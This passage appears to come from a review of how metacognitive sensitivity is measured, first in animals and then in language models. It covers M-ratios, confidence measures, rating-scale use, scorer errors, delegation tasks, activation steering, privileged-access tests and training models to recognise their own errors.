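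The evidence is suggestive, but the difference between the tasks was only just significant in both experiments (p = 0.05 and 0.03), and each M-ratio came from 60 trials. The points also gave participants little reason to choose the circle when they were unsure. If an answer has a probability q of being right, the triangle is worth 30 × (2q − 1) points on average and the circle 10 × (2q − 1). The triangle is better whenever q is above 0.5, even if the participant is only slightly more confident than when guessing. But in Kornell's memory task, the low-confidence icon guaranteed a reward, so a monkey had a good reason to choose it when unsure.

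Even a clear result would show only that a task can be done without declarative metacognition, not that monkeys do it that way. It also would not rule out procedural metacognition, since feelings of doubt could guide people's bets without mindreading. In 2009, Hampton tentatively regarded introspection as the best explanation of the 2001 results because the alternatives considered had failed. Hampton (2019) still held that some metacognition in animals appears to rely on private mental states.

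### Why scores cannot yet rank species

These experiments do not show how animals rank in metacognitive ability. Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own cognitive processes, while pigeons have often failed tests of this ability. But passing or failing a test does not measure efficiency, and the existing scores are not comparable.

Opt-out results depend heavily on how willing an animal is to take risks. The ideal observer with a d' of 2 gets 84% of forced trials right. If it takes a test only when its evidence is at least 0.5 units from the criterion, it is 7 percentage points more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones. The advantage rises to 12 points with a cut-off of 1 unit and 15 points with a cut-off of 2. A bolder species would therefore seem to have worse metacognition than a cautious one, even if both had equally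 good information about their own accuracy.

This may have happened with capuchins. They often fail opt-out tasks that macaques pass, but do better on other kinds of task. Watson notes that they are also more tolerant of risk, possibly because of how they find food in the wild.

Watson's computer model shows how such differences could evolve. Each simulated animal repeatedly chose between a certain reward and a risky task, and evolution could change both its general willingness to take the risk and how accurately it estimated its chance of success. Metacognition evolved despite carrying a penalty when success was unpredictable, and also when the task was usually too hard but the reward was large. When the task was easy and the reward was large, animals that were very willing to take risks did as well as those with good metacognition. A species that nearly always takes the test may therefore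 have had little need for metacognition, or may have it but rarely use it in that situation.

Raw scores also depend on how hard each species finds the type 1 task. M-ratios correct for this, but they exist for very few species and depend on which behaviour is used as a proxy for confidence. Even among macaques, an M-ratio based on reaction time and one based on waiting don't measure the same behaviour. Neither is comparable with a human M-ratio from a four-point rating scale, because a poor sense of time would lower the score of a rat or monkey but not that of a person pressing a key.

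The animals in these studies may not represent their species. Most experiments use only a few, and individuals differ widely, as the seven jays did. Cai and colleagues' monkeys had trained on a version of the memory task for more than six months. Watson points out that many groups of animals remain untested and that scientists have documented few clear failures, so nobody knows how common metacognition is or how many times it has evolved.

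A fairer comparison would give different species the same type 1 task, with difficulty adjusted so that d' is the same, and use the same graded proxy for confidence and several hundred trials per animal. Waiting time is the best candidate for this proxy so far, because it already works in rats and monkeys and people could do the same task. Experimenters would still have to measure each species' sense of time and patience separately, for example by training animals to wait for rewards that don't depend on a choice.

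## Scores of metacognitive sensitivity in language models

Experimenters can ask a language model how confident it is, which they cannot do with a rat or a monkey. They can also look at the probabilities the model calculated while producing its answer. These two measures of confidence often differ, so a score applies to a model only as tested with a particular measure.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token.

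### Four kinds of confidence

Suppose an experimenter asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra". There are four common ways to get a confidence value for this answer.

| Method | What the experimenter does |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Asks the model for a number, such as 0 to 100 |
| Token probability | Reads off how probable the tokens in the answer were |
| P(True) | Shows the model its answer, asks if it is true, and reads off the probability of the token for "true" |
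| Agreement | Asks the same question many times and counts how many answers match |

If an answer has several tokens, multiplying their probabilities would penalise long answers. Researchers therefore often average the logarithms:

confidence = (1/L) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

where L is the number of tokens.

The four values can disagree because they measure different things. Token probability depends on wording as well as content. If the model is equally likely to begin with "Canberra" or "The capital is", the first token has a probability of only about 0.5, even if the model would name the same city either way. Agreement avoids this problem if answers that mean the same thing count as matches, but a model that has learned a common misconception may answer "Sydney" every time.

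When a language model is asked to state its confidence as a number, its answer is generated text, so it depends partly on which numbers usually follow such a request. Training can also distort the answer. Steyvers and Peters note that developers train models to give responses people like, and that people tend to prefer responses without expressions of uncertainty.

Token probabilities usually separate correct answers from errors better than stated confidence does. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three small models on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia sets. It reported an average AUROC2 of 0.82 for a measure based on the answer's first token, 0.79 for agreement in meaning and 0.70 for stated confidence.

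But the ranking depends on the model and the task. For questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found that a Gemini model had an AUROC2 of 0.81 for stated confidence and 0.51, close to chance, for P(True). With GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that the ranking also depended on how the scores were evaluated. On hard science questions, agreement correlated best with correctness, while stated confidence was best for choosing which answers to discard. The test had only 50 questions, so either result could be due to chance.

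Small details of the method vary too. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) lists "true" as option A in its P(True) prompt and uses the probability of the letter A as the confidence value. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) audits earlier comparisons of these methods and notes one that doesn't state which prompt the model was given when its token probabilities were measured.

### M-ratios on two-choice tasks

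The most direct application of meta-d' to language models comes from Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*. They tested three models from 2025 (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508) on tasks with two possible answers, as the method requires. The model judged whether a piece of text was positive or negative (task A), whether a sentence came from speech or writing (task B), and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence (task C). The model gave its answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 in the same response.

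Each model judged 20,000 sentences in task A and 10,000 in each of the other tasks, with a new conversation for every sentence. Task A needed more sentences because the models made few errors on it.

| Task | Model | d' | M-ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| B: speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
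| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| C: deleted "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios were reliably below 1, so the models' ratings used much, but not all, of the information available under the signal detection model. GPT-5's M-ratio hardly changed between tasks, while its AUROC2 fell from 0.87 to 0.73. DeepSeek showed the same pattern. Across the nine combinations, AUROC2 and d' had a rank correlation of 0.9, so AUROC2 mostly indicated how easy the task was.

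AUROC2 and M-ratio can therefore rank models in opposite orders. DeepSeek in task A had a higher AUROC2 than Mistral in task B (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). Servajean and Servajean chose this comparison to illustrate the problem, and it involves different tasks as well as different models. Within each task, the two measures ranked the models in the same order, except for GPT-5 and Mistral in task A, which did not differ meaningfully on either measure.

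The low AUROC2 scores come partly from type 1 performance and partly from how the models used the rating scale. They used the whole scale only in task A. In task C, Mistral used essentially two of the five ratings and had a meta-d' of 0.86. An unbiased ideal observer with a d' of 0.86 and a continuous scale would have an AUROC2 of about 0.64, well above Mistral's 0.55. Scale use therefore explains some of the gap between tasks, which is another reason not to compare the models' raw scores.

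The M-ratios have weaknesses as well. The sentences varied in difficulty, and mixing difficulty levels inflates scores in people. Servajean and Servajean also assumed equal variance, although each trial presented a single sentence rather than a pair.

In a second experiment, the models were told that one of the two answers would be very risky if wrong. In most cases they gave that answer less often. For GPT-5 in task B, the criterion moved from −0.13 to −1.21 or 1.00, depending on which answer was risky. Switching answers at random would have lowered d', but d' clearly changed in only 4 of 27 comparisons. The models seem mostly to have switched answers for which the evidence was weak.

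### Rating scales

People can use most of a confidence scale from 0 to 100, but language models rarely do. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models from 2025 and early 2026 on general-knowledge questions, school mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions. The three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of each model's confidence ratings. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers.

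Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100% confidence for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were correct. GPT-5.2's most common confidence rating was 95, and 85% of the answers with that rating were correct.

Dai and Wang then changed the scale while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The table shows AUROC2 on the usual scale and the M-ratios they report on three scales, averaged over the three sets of questions.

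| Model | Most frequent value | AUROC2, 0–100 | M-ratio, 0–20 | M-ratio, 0–100 | M-ratio, 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

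Every model scored highest on the scale from 0 to 20. When 60 meant "no confidence at all", the models' ratings stayed near the top of the new range instead of spreading across it. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, the models still tended to give multiples of five, and up to 21% of a model's ratings were well outside the permitted range. This suggests that the ratings depend partly on which numbers a model tends to produce.

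### Questions without two possible answers

These M-ratios may not measure efficiency. Cacioli objected to using the M-ratio for open-ended questions because treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two stimuli forces the ratio close to 1.

A simplified example shows why. High confidence counts as the answer "correct". Suppose a model's confidence follows a normal curve with a mean of 0 for errors and 1 for correct answers, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. A cut-off at 0.5 gives a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 31%, so

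d' = 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1

To get meta-d', the experimenter uses another cut-off on the same two curves. At 1.5, the rates are 31% and 7%, so

meta-d' = −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1

The M-ratio is 1. If the model's confidence were twice as informative, with means 2 units apart, d' and meta-d' would both be 2 and the M-ratio would still be 1. Because d' and meta-d' measure the distance between the same two curves, their ratio can't measure how well confidence reflects the type 1 evidence.

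The ratio can differ from 1 if the curves have different widths. If the curve for correct answers is 1.28 times as wide, the same cut-offs give 0.89 and 1.11, a ratio of about 1.25. In real data from four models, Cacioli found a rank correlation of 0.95 between M-ratios calculated this way and the relative widths of the two curves.

The objection also applies to Dai and Wang's formulas. Two of their three question sets were multiple-choice, with four options per question in the general-knowledge set, and the third had mathematics problems with free numerical answers. They define d' as z(H₁) − z(F₁), where H₁ is the share of correct answers with confidence above a cut-off and F₁ is the share of errors above it. They define meta-d' as z(H₂) − z(F₂), using the same two shares but possibly a different cut-off. If the cut-offs were the same, the M-ratio would be exactly 1.

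Dividing the reported meta-d' by the M-ratio gives a d' between 1.92 and 2.01 for all six models on the scale from 0 to 100, although their accuracy ranged from 68% to 81%. The M-ratio is therefore always about half of meta-d' and does little to correct for type 1 performance. GPT-5.2's implied d' is also 2.0 on the scale from 60 to 100, where its meta-d' was much lower. If d' was calculated from the confidence ratings, as in the formula, it should have fallen too.

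The advantage of the 0–20 scale is also uncertain because scores may differ between scales partly because of where the cut-off for high confidence falls. Dai and Wang converted all ratings to values from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.9, or in a second analysis above 0.95, as high confidence. With the 0.9 cut-off, only a 5 counts as high on the 0–5 scale, while both 19 and 20 do on the 0–20 scale. With the 0.95 cut-off, a 95 on the 0–100 scale no longer counts as high, although it is GPT-5.2's most common rating. AUROC2 on each scale would be a better test because it does not depend on one cut-off.

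Researchers can avoid the problem by turning each question into a choice between two answers. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), Wang and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions in 2025, using a ratio much like the M-ratio. The two-choice format makes d' meaningful but changes the task, because a model may recognise a correct answer that it would not have produced.

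### Metacognitive information and a faulty scorer

Cacioli instead used meta-I₂ᵣ, the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. The study tested four small models from 2024 on 5,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA question set and 3,000 from the Natural Questions set. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures, giving 224,000 trials. Confidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

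| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Meta-I₂ᵣ, TriviaQA | AUROC2, TriviaQA | Meta-I₂ᵣ, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 48% | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56% | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58% | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 63% | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.11 |

On TriviaQA, confidence removed 30% of the uncertainty about whether Llama-3-8B-Base was right (meta-I₂ᵣ), but only 15% for Gemma. Cacioli describes Gemma's confidence as the least informative on both sets of questions, but by these figures Mistral's was less informative on Natural Questions. AUROC2 and meta-I₂ᵣ ranked the models in the same order on each set. Neither measure corrects for type 1 performance.

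Higher meta-I₂ᵣ had a practical benefit. Gemma was the most accurate model when the models answered every question, but if each answered only the half on which it was most confident, Llama-3-8B-Instruct would be right 83% of the time and Gemma 80%. All four models' confidence was least informative on questions about science and technology.

The most striking result in earlier versions of the study was largely an error. Mistral appeared to have the lowest accuracy and the most informative confidence, and the ranking of the models by meta-I₂ᵣ was exactly the reverse of their ranking by accuracy. Those versions marked answers with a program that looked for a close match with an accepted answer, so it often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences. For example, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" would not closely match "Canberra".

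Cacioli compared the program's marks with 1,200 human judgments and found that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. A corrected program also accepts any answer that contains the right name. With this program, Mistral's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 43% to 56% and its meta-I₂ᵣ fell from 0.33 to 0.21, which moved Mistral from first place to third. The rank correlation between accuracy and meta-I₂ᵣ weakened from −1 to −0.8 on TriviaQA and disappeared on Natural Questions.

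Random marking errors would normally make confidence look less informative, but these errors made Mistral's confidence look more informative, possibly because the model gave lower token probabilities to its longer answers. Its confidence would then partly predict an answer's length, and therefore its mark. In a further check, 18% of the answers that the corrected program rejected were correct, and this rate differed between models.

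Using another language model to mark the answers does not remove this risk. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) tested several models as judges and found agreement scores ranging from 0.38 for Gemma-2-9B to 0.76 for Claude Opus 4.7. Rewording the prompt could also change how well a judge marked the same model's answers.

Errors in the human labels matter more as models improve, because they make up a larger share of the models' apparent mistakes. GPT-5 had a d' of 3.24 on Servajean and Servajean's task A, and only about 5% of its answers were marked wrong. If 1% of the human labels were wrong, nearly a fifth of these apparent mistakes would be correct answers. GPT-5 would probably have been confident in many of them, which would make its metacognitive sensitivity look worse than it was.

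### Hard questions and individual mistakes

Even when AUROC2 is measured accurately, a model can score well by recognising which questions are hard for everyone. Moran and Whiting (2026) tested for this in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They collected yes-or-no confidence judgments from 20 leading models on six sets of questions, then checked whether two models that differed in confidence on a question also differed in performance on it.

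The relation between confidence and performance collapsed when the questions on which all the models agreed were removed. The models seemed to rank the difficulty of factual questions similarly and to differ mainly in how difficult a question had to be before they reported low confidence. A model could therefore get a good AUROC2 by using this shared difficulty, which would be the equivalent of a public cue in animal research, without any information about its own particular gaps.

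Mathematics appeared to be an exception, but Moran and Whiting found that models with step-by-step reasoning tried to solve the problem when asked how confident they were, so the models' confidence reflected the result of that attempt.

Token probabilities may reflect more than a question's difficulty. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B, a small model from 2025, simple visual judgments about contrast, size and shape. The model's token probabilities predicted which answers were correct even among trials with similar stimulus strength, so differences in difficulty can't fully explain the relation, at least on these tasks. The two studies used different models, tasks and kinds of confidence, so they don't directly contradict each other.

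Some models' stated confidence doesn't even help identify hard questions. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) describes three response patterns among 20 leading models, and two of the patterns contain no information about which answers are right. It recommends checking for such patterns before calculating any other score, much as clinical psychologists check a questionnaire for careless or distorted answers.

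### Recent models and comparisons with people

The most recent type 2 scores include Dai and Wang's AUROC2 values for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but developers had released stronger models by late 2026.

Metacognitive sensitivity is hard to measure in the best models because they make too few mistakes on existing tests. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested five OpenAI models on 108 forced-choice medical questions. AUROC2 was 0.92 for GPT-5, 0.87 for GPT-4.1-nano, 0.79 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.64 for GPT-5-nano. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so it has no AUROC2. The other scores are uncertain because they are based on few errors. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-nano each made six and GPT-4.1-mini made four, so one unusual error could change their ranking.

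Few studies have compared language models with people on the same questions, and most of those used older models. *Generative AI as a metacognitive agent* (2024) compared people with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and three other models on a test of judgment for professional coaches. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study by Cash and colleagues in which people and chatbots predicted Oscar winners and identified drawings, among other tasks. In the drawing task, ChatGPT-4 performed about as well as people.

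Liu and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that models can have higher metacognitive sensitivity than people on some tasks, but warn that such experiments often use fewer than 50 examples. They also note that the models in Cash's study, unlike the human participants, had trouble adjusting their confidence after seeing how well they had done.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for *ConfidenceBench*, which compared 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some questions were practically unanswerable, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day. One volunteer answered the same questions, with internet access and one minute for each. The benchmark used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. Lower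 scores are better.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103, and the volunteer had 0.105. The Brier score combines accuracy, calibration and sensitivity, so test-takers with similar scores can differ greatly in these components. Gemini got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143, so varying its confidence improved its score by 28%. The volunteer got 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 by stating that figure every time, so varying their confidence improved their score by about half.

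The volunteer did more than recognise the unanswerable questions. Based on the accuracies reported for the four kinds of question, someone whose confidence always matched the average accuracy for each kind would have scored 0.157. The volunteer scored much better, at 0.105, so their confidence must also have separated correct answers from errors within at least some kinds. This suggests the volunteer's confidence was more informative than Gemini's, but the result comes from one person, and Gemini had less room for improvement because it made fewer mistakes.

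None of these comparisons provides M-ratios for people and models on the same task. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), in which models choose whether to keep or withdraw each answer, lists graded confidence ratings and comparisons with people as future work. Servajean and Servajean's tasks would be a good starting point, because people could judge the same sentences on the same five-point scale. Researchers would need to test several prompts and scales for each model. Twenty thousand trials give a precise score for one prompt but don't show how much it would change with another.

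## Whether language models use internal signals of confidence

Moran and Whiting's results suggest that much of language models' stated confidence reflects how hard a question is for any model, which an outside observer could also judge. Researchers have tested whether models also use information about their own processing. Behavioural tests check whether a model's choices follow its own earlier performance after controlling for how hard the questions look. Causal tests alter activity inside the model to see whether its choices change. Tests of privileged access compare how well a model predicts its own performance with how well another model predicts it from the same evidence.

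### Delegating and second chances

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts animal opt-out tasks for language models. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how a fictional teammate did on 50 questions. It can then answer each new question or pass it to the teammate, with the goal of maximising the team's score. If the teammate is right 40% of the time, the model should delegate whenever its own chance of being right is below 40%.

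The model has already answered the same questions in a baseline test, so researchers have its answer even to the questions it delegates. Most animal studies lack this information.

Ackerman tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 on hard science questions and obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. The analysis used partial correlation, which measures how two variables are related after removing what other variables can predict. It controlled for topic, answer type, question length and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. Where token probabilities were available, it also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

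Many models delegated a larger share of the questions they had got wrong than of those they had got right, but the highest partial correlation between baseline correctness and delegation decisions in any of the four question sets was 0.3. Baseline correctness therefore explained at most about 9% of the variation in decisions that the controls left unexplained. Few models showed the effect on all four sets, and newer models generally did better.

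Ackerman then replaced correctness with the entropy of the model's baseline answer:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to option i. Four equally likely options have an entropy of 2 bits, while one option at 97% and three at 1% have 0.24 bits. The highest partial correlation between entropy and delegation was nearly 0.5. It can exceed the correlation with correctness because a model may act on its uncertainty even if that uncertainty is a poor guide to its errors. In the baseline test, token probabilities had an AUROC2 of only 0.5 to 0.75.

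The models made limited use of this information. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its teammate scored higher together than the better of the two would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another. Surface cues often predicted delegation as well as entropy did, and many of these cues were misleading. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though they answered these more accurately than average.

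As in the animal studies, competition between responses could explain the result. If no answer has a high probability, the token for "delegate" may be the most probable one. Ackerman tested this with a version in which the model first said only whether it would delegate and answered later. The effect was weaker but generally remained.

A more serious limitation is that these controls remove only the cues that Ackerman measured. A question's difficulty for language models can differ from its estimated difficulty for college graduates, so the accuracy of other models on the same question would be a better control.

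The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The prompt repeats a baseline question and tells the model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing that answer. To succeed, the model must avoid the answer it would otherwise give. Because models sometimes change their answers anyway, Ackerman also used a neutral prompt, which said that the earlier response had been lost. The score is

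(change rate in the game − change rate with neutral prompt) / (1 − change rate with neutral prompt)

A model that changes 20% of its answers after the neutral prompt and 50% in the game scores 0.375. The best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

Models could also change more answers by choosing at random, picking implausible options or making their choices noisier. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of these strategies could explain. But these models may have worked out the answer again internally and then avoided it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises this objection to tests of self-prediction, arguing that a model can simulate its answers in this way without representing its own thinking. The game also does not measure metacognitive sensitivity, because it tests which answer a model would give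 rather than how likely that answer is to be right.

### Steering confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence affects a model's decision to answer. Models first answered 1,000 four-option factual questions, which gave a token probability for each answer. They were then given the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

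GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted these abstentions much better than the questions' difficulty did. Difficulty was measured by how often GPT-4o answered a question correctly over 20 runs with the options shuffled. But its abstentions followed its confidence only loosely, and accuracy rose only from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on the ones it answered. Its token probabilities had an AUROC2 of 0.90, so if it had abstained on the same number of questions but always on those where its confidence was lowest, about 94% of its remaining answers would have been right, assuming normally distributed confidence.

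To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma 3 27B's activations, the numbers the model calculates internally as it processes text. They selected 25 correct answers for which the chosen option was much more probable than abstaining, and 25 for which the gap was small. They subtracted the second group's average activations from the first group's to get a steering vector, a pattern that should represent high confidence. They then added or subtracted this vector while the model answered 500 other questions.

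The abstention rate was 28.2% without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The steering vector clearly affects abstention, but it may not represent confidence in the answer. Because the two groups differed in how probable abstaining was, the vector might simply make the tokens for options 1 to 4 more probable relative to the token for option 5 (abstaining). Similarly, making an opt-out button less attractive to a monkey would reduce opting out without making the monkey more confident.

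Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule for abstaining. However, they measured confidence as the probability of the best option minus the probability of abstaining. Gemma always gave the most probable response, so it abstained exactly when this difference was negative, and a measure so close to the decision can't show whether monitoring caused it.

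The experiment also doesn't fully separate monitoring from the choice of answer. As the share of questions Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. If steering did not change individual answers, Gemma was right on about 51% of the extra questions, so the questions it had been declining were only slightly harder for it than the ones it answered.

Stronger evidence for monitoring comes from a separate step in which the models saw their first-round answers and rated how likely each was to be correct. These ratings correlated with token probability at only 0.3 to 0.4, and they predicted abstention in all four models even after the researchers controlled for token probability. Abstention therefore seems to depend on more than token probability. A better causal test would be to build the vector from trials with no option to abstain, then check whether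 it changes both ratings and abstentions without changing the chosen answer.

### Privileged access

A model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outside observer lacks. In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first's behaviour from the same records. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first model predicted itself more accurately than the second did. Both had learned from the same evidence, so the first seemed to have another source of information. But its advantage was often limited to simple settings.

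Song and colleagues found no such advantage in two other tests. In one, they asked 21 models for judgments about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared these with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of similar models. In the other test, models reported their own temperature setting. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that their answers followed the style of the text instead of the setting. A model that had just written a "crazy" sentence usually reported a high temperature, and another model that read the same text judged the temperature equally well.

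To test whether language models can recognise their own errors, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether each of them would answer exam questions correctly. When shown only the question, the two models did about equally well, with accuracies of 77.6% and 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no special knowledge of their own correctness.

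These two figures are weak evidence, however. Llama got 78.3% of the questions right, so a program that always predicted success would have done about as well as Llama did at predicting its own success. A comparison based on AUROC2 would be more informative. When the predictors were also given the answers, Qwen predicted both models' success better than Llama did, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

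Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suggest why an advantage from a model's own internal signals might be hard to find. Pairs of their three models were, on average, both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. Someone who knew only whether one model was right could therefore predict another's success about 80% of the time, which would hide most of the information each model has about its own correctness.

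Researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's correctness from its own activations or from another model's. On the full set of questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. On factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5%. There was still no advantage in mathematics.

This test probably exaggerates the advantage because, when exactly one of two models is right, any sign of success in one model's activations leads to the wrong prediction about the other. The result still suggests that each model's activations contain information specific to its own knowledge, since otherwise they would not produce these wrong predictions. But finding this information with a probe does not show that the model uses it when it reports confidence.

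Later results are also mixed. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which models needed much less training data to learn to explain themselves than to explain other models. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two models with about 8 billion parameters learned to predict how they would respond to altered prompts, and each predicted the other's responses as well as the other predicted its own. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks but neither universal nor reliable. For confidence in factual answers, the evidence so far supports at most a small advantage from such access.

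### Training models to recognise their errors

Models can learn to give more informative confidence reports even without privileged access. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this called ESMA in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. It makes many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its parameters. For every trivia question, it asks each copy for the answer and, in a separate conversation, whether it knows the answer. A copy earns one point for answering correctly and another if its yes or no matches whether its answer was correct. The method then moves the model's parameters towards those of the best-scoring copies and repeats the process.

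Park and colleagues trained five models, and three Qwen2.5 models reached an AUROC2 of about 0.75. The 3-billion-parameter version had started at 0.60, but its accuracy also rose, from 36% to 51%, and AUROC2 depends on type 1 performance. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gives the clearest evidence that training improved metacognitive sensitivity, because it was the only one of the five whose accuracy did not rise. Its accuracy fell by one percentage point, while its type 2 d' rose from 0.20 to 0.93. Type 2 d' is sensitive to bias, but this model's AUROC2 also improved.

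Two further tests checked whether the models had learned more than how to respond to one prompt. In the first, the 3-billion-parameter model could answer "I don't know", which it had not practised. Its decisions to answer or decline matched its correctness on 78% of questions, up from 60%. In the second, the smallest model learned facts about fictional events before ESMA training on real trivia. Its type 2 d' on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, so it wasn't relying on familiarity with real people and places. But it had studied only half of the fictional questions and got 51% right. If the test included both halves, the model could have done well just by recognising the questions it had studied.

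Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of rising accuracy. For each training question, they collected several answers from the model and measured how often the answers agreed. They converted this agreement into the accuracy usually found at that level of agreement, then trained the model to state that number as its confidence. The model also learned to give its own most common answer, whether or not it was correct, so its accuracy barely changed. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC2 rose from 0.53 to 0.76.

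The model was also trained on a comparison task, in which it chose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. The table shows the AUROC2 of GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence on questions from three subjects that were not part of its training.

| Test questions | Before training | Trained to state confidence | Trained to compare questions | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
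| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training to state confidence carried over to new subjects but did not improve comparisons between questions, and training on comparisons did not improve stated confidence. If either kind of training had given the model better access to a single confidence signal, both tasks should have improved. Training on both tasks helped GPT-4.1-mini more broadly, but it left Llama 3.1 70B worse at comparisons than training on comparisons alone did.

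If a model's confidence scores still predict its errors on new subjects, it has learned more than which topics it is bad at. This doesn't show that the model monitors itself, because a better general sense of what makes questions hard would also transfer. Xiao and colleagues found that a small model trained on the records of eight models predicted those models' correctness better than predictors trained on one model each. Learning about other models' mistakes can therefore improve confidence scores without any introspection. Researchers could test for self-monitoring by training a second model on the same confidence targets and checking whether it predicts the first model's errors as well as the first model does.

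### Detecting injected concepts

Confidence is hard to study partly because nobody knows what a model's internal confidence should be on a given question. Experimenters can avoid this problem by changing the model's internal state and asking whether it detects the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations when a prompt asked about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

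This is a yes-or-no detection task with the injection as the signal, so d' applies. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept on about 20% of injection trials and had no false alarms in 100 control trials. Counting half a false alarm instead of zero gives a d' of about 1.7 and a very strict criterion. This estimate is rough because the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%, which would lower d' to about 1.0.

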